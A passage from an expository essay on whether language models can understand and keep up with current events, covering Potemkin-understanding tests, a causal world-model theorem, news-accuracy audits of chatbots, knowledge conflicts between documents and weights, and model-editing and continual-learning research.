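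The argument is that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, a "keystone", that nobody with a human misunderstanding would get entirely right. An interpretation of a concept can be represented as a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with f\* as the correct interpretation. A system has Potemkin understanding if its f matches f\* on the keystone but not everywhere else. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a good exam result is much weaker evidence that a model understands a concept than that a student does.

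Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often models that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it. The models failed 40% of the time when writing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when editing one. When deciding whether something was an example, they were wrong 27.5% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

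*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the scaling makes the numbers look worse than they are. This is fair for the 0.55, but the critic also halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not scaled. The critic's better point is that students pass exams by memorising definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no measured human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues rely instead on examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The critic still suspects that people would fail less often than the models, which seems right for rhymes but is less obvious for game theory.

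The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was a valid example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so under 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was more self-consistent than the related DeepSeek-V3 but worse at editing examples, so a model can apply a concept consistently and still get it wrong.

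These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are surely different now, but the method is still useful. *PotARCin* (2026) applies the same argument to abstract visual puzzles, which a model might solve without understanding the rule behind them. For current events, the lesson is to test any explanation a model gives on several cases that depend on it.

### Does adapting well require a causal model?

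These tests all look for failures. Richens and Everitt instead proved that a system that adapts well enough must have learned something about causes. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision after somebody has changed its environment. The agent's regret, δ, is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best possible decision.

An invented example shows how decisions can give away a causal model. An aid agency must decide whether to send a convoy into Caracas. It gains 1 if the road is open, loses 1 if the road is blocked, and gets 0 if it stays put, so it should go whenever the road is more likely than not to be open. A tester now tells the agency that, with probability q, somebody will pay the army's overdue wages, and that otherwise somebody will block the road. The chance of an open road is then

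q × P(open | do(army paid))

The tester raises q gradually, and the agency switches from staying to going at q = 0.625. The product is 0.5 at the switching point, so the agency must be acting as if paying the army gives an 80% chance of an open road. If the agency always makes the best possible decision, 80% must also be the true figure. The tester can work this out from the agency's choices, without asking it what paying the army would do.

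Richens and Everitt proved that enough tests of this kind reveal the whole network of causes that affect the payoff, including causes the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the tester recovers an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change. The result doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it applies to neural networks as well as people.

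The theorem has demanding conditions, though:

- The agent does well after changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and after random mixtures of those changes.
- Somebody tells the agent what has changed.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. A forecast usually meets this condition, but a decision to impose sanctions doesn't.

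Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the last condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims to have done so. Richens and others followed up with *General agents contain world models* (2025). The theorem has rare exceptions in which a change does not affect the expected payoff and so does not affect the agent's decisions.

The theorem doesn't show that a bot with a good record on Metaculus has a causal model of Venezuela, because the record covers one history and the theorem requires success across a huge range of altered ones. The orbit network predicted planets accurately without Newton's law, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody had shown that the network could cope with changes to the forces. In the theorem, "learned a causal model" means only that a tester could reconstruct the model from the agent's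 decisions. The network may not store the model in one place or be able to explain it.

Applying the theorem to a chatbot would require listing everything that matters to events in Venezuela and knowing the best decision after each possible change. Nobody knows all those decisions, because nobody can replay the events with one thing changed, such as the army being paid. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Good doctors can do this for some treatments, but no doctor could do it for every conceivable change to the human body. People therefore don't have complete causal models by the theorem's full standard either, so it is more useful to compare which changes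 a person or a network can handle.

Freeciv is one of the few settings where researchers could make that comparison, because they can change the game world and measure what the best decision would have been. Opus 4.5's score after the switch to a republic suggests it would have failed the theorem's first condition on one of the simplest changes available.

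## How deployed assistants handle the news

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news want to know something simple, such as who the Pope is. Several organisations have audited the answers, but they test whole products, so a wrong answer is evidence against neural networks only if the network caused the error.

### Who is the Pope?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

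| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with faults other than inaccuracy. Only 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, and the four products were almost level on that measure, at 18 to 22%. Gemini did so badly overall because its answers often had missing, irrelevant or unverifiable sources. That is a serious fault in a news product, but it has little to do with whether a network can model current events.

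The outdated answers are more relevant to the claim. Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current Pope in at least one test. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death, which is good evidence for the critic because the new fact didn't change the conclusion that depended on it. Gemini also described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that showed it had happened.

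Other outdated answers came from outdated sources. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The search returned the wrong article, but a careful reader would have checked the date.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among the answers it assessed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The products may have improved more than this, because the first round included some paid versions and the second used only free ones. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also did not test how well people would have answered.

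### Where the errors of 2026 came from

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tried to separate the causes. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages and put them to six chatbots with search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Removing the five answer options from a separate day's questions lowered average accuracy from 87% to about 70%.

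Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, mostly by majority vote.

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found too little relevant material | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was malformed | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
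| It misread the right source | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The last five rows are the most relevant to the claim that a network can't correctly model something new, because in those cases the network apparently had the evidence but used it incorrectly. These rows contain 289 errors, or 2.3% of all 12,600 answers.

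The true figure could be higher. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the model often writes the search query and chooses among the results, so it may have contributed to the errors in the first two rows. The second row also often includes errors caused by confusion about dates. On the other hand, some answers counted as errors in that row were barely wrong. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10 to 12%, and the scoring counted the English figure as wrong. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, largely because its search turned up English sources instead of Hindi ones.

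With search switched off, accuracy on the questions about the United States and Canada fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the news continues stories the assistants learned about in training, and the answer options further narrow the possibilities.

For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories without giving them access to search. The models showed at least some knowledge in about three-quarters of answers about events before their training cutoffs. For later events, only 11% of the cheaper models' answers and 7% of the stronger models' answers were accurate.

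The companies' models differed greatly in how often they made something up. OpenAI's cheaper model gave a substantive answer about 72% of the later stories, and most of those answers were wrong. It reported that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates in June 2024, when the bank had cut them. Anthropic's cheaper model gave a substantive answer about only 7% of later stories and usually acknowledged that it didn't know. Claude was also the researchers' main AI tool, which may have favoured it in the coding of answers, but probably not by enough to explain a gap this large. OpenAI's stronger model gave substantive answers about 24%. So whether a network invents or denies events after its cutoff, as ChatGPT did on the morning of the Maduro raid, depends on how the company trains it.

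The opposite mistake is to accept a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions so that "insufficient information" became the right answer. One question asked for a description of six avalanche survivors, using details that the article had given about the nine dead. Grok 4 answered 70% correctly, Claude 46% and GPT-5 19%, when guessing would give 17%. The multiple-choice format probably makes the models look worse than they would in conversation. Claude often picked a wrong option even though it pointed out the false detail 78% of the time, and in a conversation the reader would have seen that warning.

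Chatbots did much better on well-known falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by other countries and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Widely spread propaganda attracts published corrections that a chatbot can find, but nobody had published corrections of the details Suzgun's team had just invented.

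The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a worse result from May 2026: the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the figure needs independent confirmation. But it doesn't necessarily conflict with scores above 90% on single facts. If each answer contains 20 facts, and each fact has an independent 98% chance of being right, about a third of answers will contain an error.

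### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In the table of errors, the row about overriding evidence best fits the critic's account. A well-known example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, the model's training data ran only through 2024, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy supplied news articles, images and search results, Gemini replied that he was uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

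Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, the model checked the headlines, and its reply included an apology ("My internal clock was wrong") and accepted the date.

This is a conflict between weights and context, in which a model's input contradicts what it learned in training. Gemini had the right evidence in its context before Karpathy turned on search, and it still gave the wrong answer. Its response had some logic, because if Karpathy was faking one article, he could be faking them all, and a tenth article added little to the first. Search results were an independent check because they came from a source he didn't control.

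The error began with a wrong assumption about the date. Companies release models months after their training data ends, and people use them for a year or more after that, so a model with no other information should assume that the date is later than its cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro still had this trouble after its release. In February 2026, with search on, it could still treat genuine news as satire or a hypothetical in its written reasoning, although it usually reached a reasonable answer. In the audit by Suzgun and colleagues that month, overriding the evidence caused 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, or only about 28 of its 2,100 answers, and under 10% of every other chatbot's errors.

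### When a document contradicts the weights

An anecdote can't show how often this happens, so researchers create such conflicts deliberately. They first ask a model a question without any documents, to find its stored answer. They then write or alter a document so that it supports a different answer, and ask again with the document in the context. If D answers follow the document and S repeat the stored answer, the model's rate of following the document is

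D / (D + S)

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models would follow a passage that contradicted their training data by replacing a name in the passage with another. The models of the time often gave the original answer, and larger models did so more often. Training on altered passages reduced the problem.

The models kept to their stored answers partly because of how the test was designed. Swapping one name can leave a passage that contradicts itself, such as an article about Paris that places the Louvre in Lima. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Jian Xie and colleagues had a language model write whole passages supporting the false answer. Models were then far more likely to follow the passage. But when the context contained evidence for both answers, they tended to favour their stored answer.

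*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The researchers changed the correct figure in a document by varying amounts. The models gave up a correct stored answer for the document's wrong one in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when they had given the stored answer a high probability or when the document's figure was far from the truth.

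No single rate of following the document is ideal, because the document may be wrong, as in *ClashEval*, or right, as in Karpathy's test. A good reader gives more weight to reliable sources and demands more evidence for stranger claims. Models seem to demand somewhat more evidence for stranger claims, which protects them from hoaxes but makes them slowest to accept the most surprising news. A model may therefore wrongly reject important but improbable news, such as the capture of a president by foreign troops.

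These experiments used models that are now old. The February 2026 audit gives a rough idea of how newer ones behave. Judges attributed 123 of its 12,600 answers, or about 1%, to overridden evidence. Most of the questions involved no conflict between the documents and what the models had learned in training, so this figure can't be used to calculate how often models follow the documents when the two conflict.

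### Putting the news into the weights

A company could avoid the conflict by updating the weights. The most reliable way is to train a new model on newer text, but this is slow and expensive. The cheaper models that Bridgman and Owen tested in February 2026 had official cutoffs between May 2024 and February 2025, so their weights were 12 to 21 months behind the news.

Training an existing model on only the new text is cheaper, but can damage what it already knows. Suppose a tiny network computes

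output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training has set both weights to 1, so that the input (1, 1) gives the correct answer, 2. A new fact requires the input (1, 0) to give 3. Because x₂ is 0, training on the new fact changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new fact is now right, but the old input gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both facts, and training would find them if it included the old example too.

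This is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a network they had trained to add one to other numbers lost that skill as they trained it to add two. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but it makes training more expensive, and nobody can include examples of everything a large model has learned.

Another approach is to edit single facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a well-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one layer's table of weights, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the network's numbers for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower) into a value v (numbers that carry facts about it). To store a new value v\* for the key k\*, it sets

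W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk\* = 1. Multiplying W_new by k\* then gives exactly v\*, and the edited model may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) times uᵀk. The method chooses u to keep that small for most subjects, but keys overlap, so each edit disturbs other facts a little. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that a long series of edits first causes gradual forgetting and then a sudden collapse.

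Editing a fact in a model often fails to change the answers that depend on it. If a model learns that Britain has a new prime minister, its answer about who is married to the prime minister should change too. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested this in *MQuAKE* (2023) and found that edited models recalled the new fact but mostly failed on questions that depended on it. Roi Cohen and colleagues got a similar result that year with 5,000 edits. In their tests, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any editing method.

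Earlier tests overstated how well models recall edited facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported a success rate of 38.5% under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier work. The earlier tests gave the model the beginning of the correct answer and checked whether it could continue.

Models also tend to generalise less flexibly from ordinary training than from text in their context. In a 2025 study, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models the same new information either in the context or through further training. The models were generally better at drawing inferences from it, such as reversing a relation between two things, when it was in the context. The gap narrowed when the researchers had a model write out such inferences and added them to the training text.

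Continual learning research aims to let a network keep learning without forgetting what it already knows. One promising method, from Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the network a large set of memory slots and updates only the few that it uses much more for a new text than for other texts. After the model learned new facts this way, its score on a set of older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training of all the weights. This was a research model, and a news service would need such updates to work every day for years. All the assistants in the 2026 news audits still depended on search for the day's events.

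### Does retrieval count?

Marcus thinks search is an unreliable addition to a system whose knowledge remains out of date. The audits partly support this view, since the chatbots lost a third or more of their accuracy on the day's news without search. Patel's complaint that language models can't learn on the job also stands, because search leaves the weights unchanged.

The opposing view is that an assistant should be judged with its search tools, just as we judge a journalist's grasp of current events while she has access to newspapers. People also look up what they have forgotten. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of someone's memory. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. But Otto wrote down and accepted those addresses himself, while a chatbot's search results come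 from strangers, so the chatbot is more like someone reading an unfamiliar newspaper.

Comparing search to a newspaper seems right for the claim that networks can't model current events. Search supplies text, but the network still has to work out who did what, which reports conflict and what follows from them. If a network could only describe its training data, giving it current news reports wouldn't help. The audits show that it usually does help. Suzgun and colleagues couldn't arrange for people to answer the same questions, so it is unknown how chatbots compare with a person using the same search engine.

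The comparison with a person reading the newspaper fails for the claim that networks can't learn from current events, because a person who reads Monday's paper reads Tuesday's differently. An assistant can imitate this by saving notes and reading them later, and some products do. Researchers could test how far notes can replace learning by having an assistant follow Venezuela for a year, then comparing its answers about new events with those of a fresh copy that has the same search tool but no notes.
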